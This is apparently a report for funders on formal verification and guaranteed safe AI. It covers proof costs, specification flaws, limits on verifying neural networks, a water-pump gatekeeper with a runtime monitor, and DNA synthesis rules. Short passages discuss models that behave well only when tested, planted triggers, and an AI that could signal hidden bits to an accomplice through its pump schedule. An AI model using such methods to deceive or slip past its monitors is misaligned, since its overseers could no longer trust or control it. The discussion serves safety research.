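Google's Anneal, a free tool that appeared in December 2026, is meant to bring such proofs to ordinary Rust programmers. The Rust compiler rules out most memory errors, but programmers can switch off some of its checks in sections they mark "unsafe". According to Lean's slides, about two thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software come from those sections. A programmer gives Anneal the program, a specification and a proof, which an AI agent may have written. Anneal translates the program into Lean, checks the proof, and lists what is proved, what is assumed and what remains unproved.

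Anneal is at an early stage. Its default settings mainly support simple code without pointers (references to places in memory), according to 凤凰网's *谷歌开源Rust形式化验证工具Anneal，尝试用数学证明代码内存安全* (2026), a Chinese news report. Unsafe Rust largely involves pointers, so the tool can't yet do much of what its makers intend. An experimental mode handles some pointers. Nobody has independently audited Anneal, and Google's *Anneal* page recommends it for finding bugs but not yet for proving that a program is correct.

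### Why a tenfold saving on proof cuts the total by 3.6

Agents make the proof cheaper, but a funder also pays for other work. For seL4, excluding the reusable tools, the proof took 11 of about 13.8 person-years, or 80%. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and its specifications took seven person-months.

Take a project that costs $1 million, with $800,000 for proof labour and $200,000 for everything else. If proof labour becomes ten times cheaper, it costs $80,000, and the total falls to $280,000. That is about 3.6 times less, not ten. In general, if a share p of the cost becomes k times cheaper, the total falls by a factor of

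1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Even if proofs were free, this project's total cost would fall only fivefold. Once proofs are ten times cheaper, another tenfold reduction in their cost would save $72,000, while halving the cost of everything else would save $100,000. A funder who expects AI companies to keep making proofs cheaper should therefore look at reducing the other costs first.

Those other costs could turn out lower or higher. AI can write code and draft specifications as well as proofs, which would reduce them. But AI also takes on bigger targets, which have more to review. The main specification of seL4 had 4,900 lines, while AlphaProof Code's proofs depend on 26,000 lines that somebody has to trust. At 100 lines a day, a careful reader would need 260 working days to review them. If extra review added $100,000 to the example project, the total would be $380,000 and the saving would drop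 to a factor of 2.6.

Proving software by hand also exposed design bugs to people who understood the system, a benefit that automatic proofs may lose. During the first stage of the seL4 proof, the team made about 300 changes to the main specification and 200 to a more detailed one. About half of these related to bugs in the kernel's design. An agent that gets stuck on a proof can also suggest changing the specification, but someone has to determine whether the change corrects a mistake or just makes the theorem easier to prove. AlphaProof Code deals with this by accepting only proofs of the specification that people approved.

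Recent projects have kept specification costs down by choosing software whose correct behavior someone had already written down. Anthropic had the fuzz tests, and Microsoft had cryptography standards that were already published. Microsoft wrote its specifications to follow those standards line by line so that reviewers could compare the two, and it could also run the specifications on the official test cases. A hospital's booking system has no such standard, so its first verified version would cost more than these examples suggest.

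### How a faulty specification passes

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has already moved from writing proofs to specifying and modelling. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the evidence supports them. The proof checker is a smaller concern. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that two alternative checkers for Lean proofs now have their own correctness proofs.

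A specification can be too weak. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong".

For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3]. But the empty list also meets both requirements, because it has no elements to violate them. A program that always returns an empty list could therefore be proved to meet the specification. The specification requires every element in the result to be a common element, but it should also require every common element to be in the result. In Lahiri's notation, this correction replaces a one-way arrow with a two-way arrow.

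An automatic test found this mistake after the experts had missed it. The test takes a known input and its correct output, changes the output to a wrong one, and checks whether the specification rejects it. Replacing [2, 3] with an empty list exposes the mistake. Across the set, such tests found three specifications that people had rated wrongly and two that copying errors had made inconsistent. The method requires someone to supply correct answers and realistic wrong ones.

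A specification can also be empty in a stricter sense, when no input satisfies its assumptions. Suppose it requires a correct result only for lists that are in strictly increasing order and contain a repeated number. No such list exists, so every program satisfies the specification, including one that deletes the user's files. A specification with thousands of lines of assumptions may contain a less obvious contradiction, between two assumptions that are far apart. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for at least one realistic input that satisfies all the assumptions.

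Other specifications are precise and complete but describe the wrong program. Lahiri's example is a request to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], which could mean returning [1, 2, 3, 4] or, with both 2s gone, [1, 3, 4]. A program can be proved correct under either reading, and only the user knows which one is right. TiCoder, a Microsoft research tool, finds inputs on which the possible programs disagree and prompts the user about them. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, so it is better evidence that the idea deserves funding than that it will work on large systems.

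AI can also help write specifications, with mixed results so far. On a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, conditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some that an older tool had missed. Another Microsoft system, 3DGen, turned the published descriptions of 20 network formats into verified programs that read those formats. Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research and took part in much of this work, still lists checking specifications as an open problem.

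### Why neural networks are harder

The figures so far are for ordinary software. Proofs about neural networks use different methods, and their cost depends more on computing than on specialists' time.

Simple range arithmetic fails on big networks because it ignores how units vary together. Better tools express each unit's upper and lower bounds as formulas in terms of the inputs, so terms that cancel in the network also cancel in the proof. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, such a tool finds that their difference is exactly zero, while range arithmetic can only place it between −1 and 1.

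The units themselves create the next difficulty. A common type passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the graph of its output bends at zero. If a unit's incoming value z could lie anywhere from −1 to 3, the tool can replace the bend with a straight upper limit, 0.75 × (z + 1). This is easy to calculate with but too loose, because at z = 0 it allows 0.75 when the true output is 0. Alternatively, the tool can treat z below zero and z above zero as separate cases and handle each exactly.

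Every split can double the work. The field's standard test cases include small networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 units to split on. Splitting on all of them would give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good tools avoid nearly all of these by splitting only where the loose limits fail. But the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in the worst cases.

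The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, an annual contest between such tools, shows what is practical. In 2023, most of its networks had between a few thousand and a few million weights. The largest, an image classifier, had 138 million, and the questions about it concerned small changes to individual pictures. The contest's transformers, the type of network behind language models, had fewer than 100,000 weights. Transformers are harder to bound because they multiply changing quantities.

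Kimi K2, a Chinese language model from 2025 whose weights anyone can download, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the contest and more than ten million times as many as the contest's transformers. Even if the tools have since become a hundred times better, the gap is still very large.

The work a proof takes depends on more than the model's size. A proof about a single photograph covers only that photograph, so a million photographs need a million proofs. Retraining changes the model's weights, and the tool then has to check every photograph again. For a chatbot, it isn't clear what to prove, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer.

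AI agents that write proofs may help less with large networks than with ordinary software. The seL4 proof depended on more than 150 facts that stay true whatever the kernel does, such as that every reference points to an object of the right type. Engineers could state those facts because they had designed the kernel around them. Nobody designed the weights of a language model, so researchers would first have to discover any similar facts that hold for them. A grant for proofs about large networks would therefore mostly pay for research into new methods, and the cost per line of seL4 or libsignal is a poor guide to the cost of that research.

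## Testing whether a proof can make AI safe in the real world

Funders who want proofs about AI behaviour don't have to wait for methods that can analyse a trillion-parameter network. In the guaranteed safe AI design, engineers check each action the network proposes against a formal world model, rather than analysing the network itself. This makes the proof much easier, but the proof is only as reliable as the world model. Supporters and critics of the design agree about most of the mathematics but disagree about how much of the world anyone can model well enough.

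### How the design would run a water pump

Dalrymple and colleagues list water supply among the critical infrastructure that the design could protect. Suppose a large learned model controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. Every hour it looks at the weather, electricity prices and past demand, and proposes running the pump for the next hour or leaving it off. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

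The formal world model calculates the volume of water in the tank after an hour as the volume before, plus what the pump adds, minus what the town uses. A running pump adds between 90 and 110 cubic metres an hour, and the town uses between 20 and 80. The model doesn't predict where in those ranges the actual values will fall. The tank therefore gains between 10 and 90 cubic metres an hour when the pump is on and loses between 20 and 80 when it is off.

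The specification requires the tank to always hold at least 200 cubic metres, as a reserve for firefighters, and at most 950, so that it doesn't overflow.

The verifier checks each proposal against the worst case. If the tank holds 300 cubic metres and the AI proposes not running the pump, at least 220 will remain, so the gatekeeper allows it. At 270, as little as 190 might remain, so the gatekeeper blocks the proposal. It also blocks a proposal to run the pump at 880, because the tank could reach 970.

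After a refusal, a backup controller takes over. It runs the pump when the tank holds less than 500 cubic metres and stops it at 500 or above. Engineers can prove once that this rule keeps the tank within its limits forever, from any permitted starting level. Every hour that the gatekeeper approves ends at a permitted starting level, so the verifier never has to check more than one hour ahead.

All of this holds only while the model is right, so a runtime monitor compares the tank's real changes with the permitted ones. If a main bursts and the outflow jumps to 300 cubic metres an hour, a tank with its pump off loses 50 cubic metres in ten minutes, but the model allows only about 13. The monitor then switches to the backup controller and calls an engineer. The monitor would also detect a stuck gauge, because the model never allows a change of zero. After a burst, the backup controller can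 only give the engineer more time to repair the main. Even with the pump running, the tank loses about 200 cubic metres an hour, so one holding 700 reaches its lower limit in two and a half hours.

### From a full proof to a bound on probability

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from ad hoc trials to tools that look inside a system for ways to break it. At levels 6 and 7, the tool would cover every case if it ran forever, but nobody can tell how much is left to check. At level 8, a formula gives the remaining gap. A level 9 verifier produces an upper limit on the probability of failure. This limit is certain to hold within the model, and it can be zero. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

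The pump's proof is at level 10, but it assumes that demand never exceeds 80 cubic metres an hour, which a careful water company might not want to promise. Suppose the company will promise only that the chance of higher demand is at most 1 in 10,000 in any hour. The proof still works, but it now shows only that the chance of the tank leaving its limits is at most 1 in 10,000 in any hour.

A limit of 1 in 10,000 per hour gives the company a nearly useless guarantee over a year. A year has 8,760 hours, and 8,760 × 0.0001 = 0.876, so the company knows only that the chance of at least one failure is no higher than 87.6%. Adding the hourly limits is valid even if bad hours come in clusters. If the hours were independent and each had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 58%. The true risk may be far lower, since high demand does no harm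 when the tank is half full, but the guarantee doesn't account for that.

The world model may also be wrong in a way nobody has thought of. If the engineers put the chance of that at 1% for the year, adding it raises the yearly limit only slightly, to 0.886. But suppose better work lowers the hourly limit to 1 in 100 million. The yearly sum falls to about 0.00009, but the total is still just over 1%, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is wrong. Beyond that point, a funder gains almost nothing from a tighter proof and should pay people to look for mistakes in the model instead.

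The company also needs evidence for the hourly limit. To be 95% confident that the chance of a breach is at most 1 in 10,000 per hour, it needs about 30,000 hours (3.4 years) of records without a breach. Bringing the yearly sum down to 1% requires an hourly limit of 1 in 876,000, which would take 300 years of such records. An engineer can avoid the wait by fitting a valve that physically can't release more than 80 cubic metres an hour from the tank.

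### Testing and the "only path" argument

The case for funding this design depends on five claims, and all five have to be true of the same application:

1. Testing can't cover every situation that matters.
2. Engineers can build a world model that is true, even if it isn't exact.
3. Somebody can write down what counts as harm.
4. A verifier can check what the AI proposes.
5. The AI is still worth having after the gatekeeper has refused everything it can't prove safe.

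The claim about testing has the most support. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A malicious developer could plant a hidden trigger that no practical test would find, and a model that can detect tests could behave well only during them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), which sets out the thinking behind the British programme, goes further, saying that the main techniques for making existing frontier models safer bring gradual improvements but can't be relied on for safety, even in combination.

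In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Tegmark and the AI researcher Omohundro draw the strongest conclusion from this, calling proof "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. They reason that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, and that simple, cheap hardware can check a proof no matter who wrote it. They argue that a system without a safety proof very probably has weaknesses, which a hostile AI will find.

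If "controllable" means "guaranteed to be under control", the conclusion is close to true by definition. The claim that unproved systems will very probably fail could be wrong, but it is plausible for large programs, given how many bugs Claude found in libraries that people had already tested heavily. However, a proof rules out only the vulnerabilities that its model includes, so an attacker who can't trick the pump's gatekeeper can still cut its wires.

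Critics reply that engineers manage without guarantees everywhere else. Both sides use bridges as an example. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4%. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that the calculations behind a modern bridge are estimates, and that nobody proves it will stand. Dickson's reading seems closer to how engineers work, although bridges don't face an intelligent opponent looking for a load that will break them.

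A funder can accept that testing is not enough without committing to a single alternative. Dalrymple's paper, co-written with Tegmark and Omohundro, recommends a portfolio of approaches that includes testing. It acknowledges that researchers might instead extract readable rules from trained networks and prove properties of those rules.

### Whether a model can be true without being exact

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain bugs, but not problems with parachutes, dust or a faulty transistor. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

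Dickson adds that even a perfect model needs data about its starting point, and this data is often missing. Researchers at Google spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. Dickson expects, at most, guarantees about rough approximations of behaviour "over short periods of time".

Ammann, another co-author of the framework paper, answers these points in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The model has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything the real system might do and possibly more. The pump's model doesn't predict who will take a shower at seven o'clock. It is still true if the town's use stays between 20 and 80 cubic metres, and data about individual households would not make the proof stronger. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, with the verifier assuming that people may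 do anything within a stated range, without guessing what is likely.

Proofs that each cover a short period can add up to a guarantee with no end date. Ammann describes an arrangement in which the verifier checks only that the AI's next steps leave the system in a state from which the backup controller can recover. The pump's one-hour proofs work this way. However, the method needs a safe fallback at every moment, and there is none once an AI has sent a persuasive email or mailed a vial of virus.

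Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, made a different objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone who proves an AI safe relative to a world model has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because they now have to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time listing the specific threats and asking whether each is real.

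This is correct, and for the pump it is intentional. The design moves the problem from a trillion weights that nobody can read to a few numbers that any water engineer can dispute. For a biology laboratory, the same approach might produce a model that nobody can check either.

In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, and described the whole agenda as "vaporware". The difficulty is real, because a model has to be wide enough to be true but narrow enough to prove something. If the water company widens the range for demand to between 20 and 400 cubic metres an hour to include burst mains, the model is more certain to be true. But the tank could then lose 310 cubic metres an hour with the pump running, and no controller can satisfy the specification. The valve on the outlet lets engineers meet both requirements by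 changing the physical system to fit the model. Omohundro makes this argument more generally in another comment on the essay, pointing out that chip makers already follow design rules that keep their products within what their models cover. Engineers cannot constrain a human body or an election in this way.

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on a condition, and the monitor checks whether that condition holds. The objection is fairer as a criticism of the word "guaranteed", which leads people to expect more than the design offers.

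Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a good enough world model must be possible, because an AI is most dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and to do that it must be able to predict the world well. But this doesn't show that improvements in AI will solve the modelling problem. The AI's knowledge may sit in weights that nobody can turn into equations. A safety proof also has to cover every possible course of events, while a plan can succeed if the planner predicts just one.

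Even an accurate model may describe a different machine from the one on site. If a contractor fits a pump that delivers 150 cubic metres an hour, the gatekeeper will let it run when the tank is at 850, expecting the level to reach at most 940, but it could reach 980. Dickson concludes that such proofs need continuous physical inspection. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular device, but concedes that people would then have to trust the hardware.

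A bet gives a rough measure of progress on proving physical systems safe. In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In the discussion below it, Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would have made three copies of such a lock by the end of 2026. A co-author of the framework paper took the bet but later put the chance of meeting the deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. If the deadline passes without a lock, that would mainly show that nobody had tried to build one.

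### Writing down harm: the case of DNA synthesis

DNA synthesis machines build strands of DNA to order, potentially including the genes of a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that in a provably safe world these machines "would not operate without a proof of safety", and that an AI that designs molecules would release only designs that were provably safe for humans.

Dickson thought this would require simulating the whole human body over several years. In 2022, the leading simulation of this type covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. A person has about 36 trillion cells, all of them more complex. Hatfield-Dodds estimated the gap at about "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

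Omohundro's later comment was that they had never meant a machine to judge which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. That is a much easier thing to prove, although the sentence about design AI in the 2023 paper does read like the harder one. The argument is partly about which of four specifications people have in mind:

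| The machine makes ... | What the proof has to cover | Main weakness | Discussed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing on a list of known pathogens | The machine's software and hardware | Misses new or altered pathogens | Dalrymple and colleagues |
| only sequences on an approved list | The machine's software and hardware | New research waits for the board | Omohundro |
| no virus that can enter human cells | How viral proteins act on the surface of human cells | Blocks some gene therapies and misses other harms | Ammann |
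| nothing that can harm people | The human body and everything people might do with the product | Far beyond current science | Dickson |

The two kinds of list turn a biological question into one about computer security, since the machine only has to compare an order with a database. A list of pathogens is still easy to get wrong. DNA can encode most of the building blocks of a protein in more than one way. If a protein has 100 blocks that can each be encoded in two ways, about 10³⁰ different sequences produce it, so the list has to name proteins as well as sequences. A customer could also order harmless-looking pieces and join them at home. An approved list avoids the encoding problem because the machine rejects any sequence that isn't on it, but its safety depends on how well the board judges each sequence and what customers could build by combining them.

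Ammann suggests a test that needs some biology, but far less than simulating a human body would. To infect someone, a virus has to get into a cell. So the verifier pairs every protein that the sequence codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and models a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect people. The test is meant to err on the side of refusal, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too. Ammann would later allow a rejected sequence if someone has an antibody that blocks the protein.

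This is a good example of a conservative specification, because it replaces "harm" with a physical event that has to happen first. But it is incomplete, because herpes viruses enter cells using several proteins together, so testing one pair at a time could miss them. A gene for a toxin, which does damage without infecting anyone, would also pass, as would a virus that kills wheat. Ammann accepts that the whole scheme is too hard for current technology.

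Harmful language is harder to rule out than harmful DNA, because there may be no physical event to forbid. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so even a rule to "only say true things" would not prevent misinformation. Ammann agrees that the design doesn't suit chatbots. Funders also can't assume that AI will turn plain-language rules into sound specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such translations are usually well-formed but often change the rule's meaning.

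### What two impossibility theorems leave possible

Hatfield-Dodds calls the weights of even a small language model "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann largely agrees but thinks this objection doesn't apply to the proposed design, in which the verifier checks a plan and not the weights. Two papers from 2026 challenge the verifier itself, with proofs that no verifier can be complete.

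*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) measures how random a piece of data is by its complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that for any fixed, sound proof system, no statement of the form "this record complies with the policy, and its complexity is above n" can be proved once n is large enough.

Suppose the system could prove, for some huge n, that a particular record has no description shorter than n. A small program could then search through all proofs until it found this one, and print the record it mentions. That program would itself be a description of the record, and it would be far shorter than n because it needs to contain only the search procedure and the number n. This contradicts the statement that was proved.

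The theorem rules out proving that behaviour is both compliant and above a certain complexity, because the complexity can't be proved. It doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above that complexity. For example, a verifier can check that every reading in a million hours of water tank data lies between 200 and 950, and so prove that the whole record complies, however random the readings are. It can't prove that the record is random, but a water company doesn't need that proof. Hasan's practical advice is to attach a proof to each output, which a gatekeeper already does.

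In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) shows that no checking procedure can approve every program that obeys a rule like "never open the safe" while approving none that break it. For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. The program obeys this rule only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared. Anyone who saw the program open the safe would know that it had broken the rule, but no amount of watching could prove that it never will.

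A gatekeeper can still work despite the theorem. It can refuse any program it can't prove safe, though this also blocks some harmless ones. It can also limit how long a program runs, which makes every rule checkable, although checking some programs takes about as long as running them. In tests on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the hard cases were rare and came mainly from programs built to defeat the checker. An untrusted AI might well write such programs, but a gatekeeper that refuses by default would block them, and the owner would lose only some useful work.

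A plan can also be safe under the specification and still carry a hidden message. A day of hourly pump decisions has up to 2²⁴ possible schedules, so an AI choosing freely among them could signal up to 24 bits to an accomplice who watches the pump. Ammann would require a proof that the proposed solution is the only one that meets the requirements. The AI could then only give that answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Most practical tasks have many acceptable answers, so the specification would have to include a rule that selects one.

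### What the AI can still do behind a gatekeeper

Keeping the pump safe limits the AI only slightly. Suppose the AI correctly forecasts that the town will use 50 cubic metres in the next hour. Without a gatekeeper, it could turn the pump off when the tank holds 250 cubic metres, but the gatekeeper makes it wait until the tank holds 280, in case the town uses 80. The AI loses 30 of its 750 usable cubic metres, or 4%, and can still buy most of its electricity at night.

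Agents that work through a series of transactions may lose much more. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which a checker intercepted most of the unsafe actions that agents attempted, but the agents still didn't reliably complete their tasks safely. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight, which the rules allow, and the checker might then block the new booking because the payment looks wrong. The customer would be stranded even though every permitted step was safe. The pump avoids this problem because its backup controller can finish the job, but a booking agent may have no equivalent.

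Research is the hardest case. In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds asked supporters to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that block dangerous outcomes without also blocking legitimate work on biosecurity. A rule strict enough to prevent a pandemic may also block researchers developing defences against one. Whether customers would accept losing legitimate uses when a rival system without these checks is available is partly a commercial question.

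### Where guarantees are likely to come first

Software and chip designs are the first place to test proofs, because they are themselves made of symbols. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one specialist reports using AI agents, on ordinary consumer subscriptions, to build and verify a complete system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, but does not claim that others could repeat this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and expects coding agents to make it affordable for much more of the infrastructure that AI runs on. Such proofs could help contain an AI that tries to break out of its computer. However, as *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) stresses, they show only that a system meets its specification.

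Tegmark hopes to extend this to AI itself by having networks write verified programs to do the work in their place. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that as networks get smarter, people will be able to extract, as verified programs, a larger share of what the networks have learned. If so, software guarantees would gradually cover tasks that only networks can do now. Funding this work would be a research bet, since it depends on that conjecture.

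Physical systems with well-understood behaviour and a safe fallback are the next candidates. Ammann names electricity grids and supply chains, and says that passenger aviation and railways already use methods of this type. Before paying for a guarantee in such a field, a funder could ask applicants for the ranges in their world model and the evidence for each, since a team isn't ready to start on proofs without those ranges. The funder could also ask for a backup controller that works from every state the AI may enter and a monitor that reacts before damage occurs.

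Software that makes DNA machines accept only approved sequences could follow fairly soon. Proving that nobody can tamper with the hardware will take longer, and developing a test for unknown viruses will take much longer than that. Neither side in this debate has a specification for chatbots, persuasion or open-ended research, so a grant in those areas would fund the search for one.

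## Comparing commercial and public returns

Proofs about software and well-understood machines are feasible, but an investor and a public agency may value the same proof very differently. The investor counts what customers will pay, while the agency also counts gains and losses to people who buy nothing. Scaling is far ahead by the investor's measure. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while no revenue figure appears to be public for any of the new verification companies. The comparison is closer by the agency's measure, because people who buy software often bear only part of the losses when it fails.

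### What scaled models earn and lose

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest results. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's revenue growth from a year earlier.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
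| Growth since the second quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Growth since a year earlier | almost threefold | about twelvefold |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

An "adjusted" figure leaves out some costs. OpenAI left out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the Wall Street Journal. Adding it back brings the loss to $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. The two revenue figures aren't strictly comparable either, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

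OpenAI's margin is improving, but its growth is still expensive. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its adjusted costs by $4.1 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with $1.24 in added costs. Some of that cost is research that may pay off later. Investors also have reason to be careful with forecasts. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue (recent sales extended over a full year) at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

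Most of Anthropic's reported loss came from an accounting adjustment, not its operations. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion was an adjustment related to financing agreements. The company's future bills matter more. It has promised to spend about $900 billion, nearly all on computing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that half of this falls due by the end of 2030. Those payments average more than $100 billion a year, while annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, so Anthropic has to keep growing to pay them from sales.

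Investors expect Anthropic to make large profits. They bought a record $81.3 billion of shares in its stock market launch in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and the company was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). For someone who bought at that price to earn 10% a year for ten years without dividends, Anthropic would have to be worth about $3.4 trillion in 2036. If shareholders then value it at 25 times annual profit, it would need to make about $135 billion a year, whereas it currently makes an operating loss.

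Demand for cloud computing is strong too. In the third quarter, revenue more than doubled at Google Cloud and grew by 48% at Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft's finance chief said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." However, Chittum (2026) also reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

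Some of this demand comes from the AI developers themselves. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) attributes much of the revenue from Amazon's own AI chips to Anthropic, which pays for computing partly with investors' money. This makes cloud revenue weaker evidence that ordinary businesses are getting their money's worth.

There is little evidence from those businesses. S&P Global wrote in March that analysts could not yet connect AI investment with appreciable returns. Its best example of a gain was inside Amazon, where customers who use the AI shopping assistant are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. But people who ask an assistant for help may already be closer to buying, so the 60% figure may overstate the assistant's effect, perhaps by a lot.

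### Who carries the risk of the borrowing

Shareholders who misjudge Anthropic lose their own money, but the debt used to build data centres can also hurt people who never invested in AI. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), AI investment has supported global growth, but its financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread.

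According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud and technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all bonds from financially sound companies. It puts these companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. The Bank also thinks this borrowing may be raising interest rates for everyone else. If it added a tenth of a percentage point, a government would pay an extra $1 billion a year on every $1 trillion it borrowed at the new rate.

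Debt-funded AI investment poses a risk to financial stability, which a public funder should subtract from the benefits of scale. A grant for verification would do almost nothing to make the debts safer. However, EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) lists weakening public trust among the dangers, along with late profits. A serious AI failure could weaken that trust, so lenders have some indirect interest in reliability too.

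### What slowing scale would cost the public

Scaling AI models could benefit the public even if AI companies don't make a profit. Many investors in Britain's railways lost fortunes in the 1840s, but the country could still use the railways.

The best argument for scaling is that one general model serves many markets. For example, Claude, which Anthropic sells to programmers and office workers, also wrote the proofs for 123 software libraries. If a developer spends $10 billion on a model that is useful in 200 trades, the cost is $50 million per trade, and extending the model to another trade costs little more. A verified system needs a new specification for each job. Customers also keep much of the value of a general model. If a doctor who pays a monthly subscription catches one more cancer, the doctor and the patient each gain far more than the fee.

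When the benefits are this large, delay does harm that later spending can't undo. AlphaFold, a learned model from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and determining one in a laboratory can take months or years. If better models led to a treatment that saved 50,000 lives a year, and slower scaling delayed it by six months, 25,000 more people would die.

The size of the delay depends on how much money moves from scaling to verification. If the five largest developers spend $80 billion a year on research computing, a $10 million grant equals about an hour of that spending. A foundation that gives this sum to verification would not noticeably delay medical progress by slowing scaling. If the developers themselves moved 1% of their budgets, and progress were proportional to spending, each year of the change would delay the treatment by about 3.7 days and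 lead to 500 more deaths. The verification work would have to prevent comparable harm to justify the change.

The true cost is probably lower. The last 1% of a research budget usually goes to less promising experiments, and a new drug still needs years of clinical trials, whichever model helped find it. AlphaFold is also a specialised network, far smaller than a frontier language model, so its success supports using learned models more than it supports spending the most money on the biggest ones.

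### Who already pays for proofs

Some industries have bought formal verification for decades without any subsidy, because a failure would cost them more than the proof.

| Buyer | What a failure costs the buyer | Why a later fix is a poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Recalls: a division error in the Pentium chip cost Intel $475 million in the 1990s | Engineers can rarely repair a finished chip |
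| Aerospace companies | Crashes, and loss of permission to fly | Each change needs fresh safety evidence |
| Cloud providers | One bug can expose thousands of customers at once | Attackers may copy the data first |
| Blockchain firms | Thieves can take the money that the code controls | Most transactions are final |
| Defence agencies | An enemy can take over a vehicle | The enemy may save the attack for a war |

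These buyers bear much of the loss themselves, and they know fairly precisely what their product has to do. Cloud providers also help pay for the tools. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, is a vice president at Amazon's cloud division and chief architect of the Lean FRO, according to Lorica.

The new companies have yet to show that other customers will follow, so their investors are betting on a market that mostly doesn't exist yet. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M* (2026) names no customers for Axiom and gives no revenue. Sequent has a paying customer but no published sales figure.

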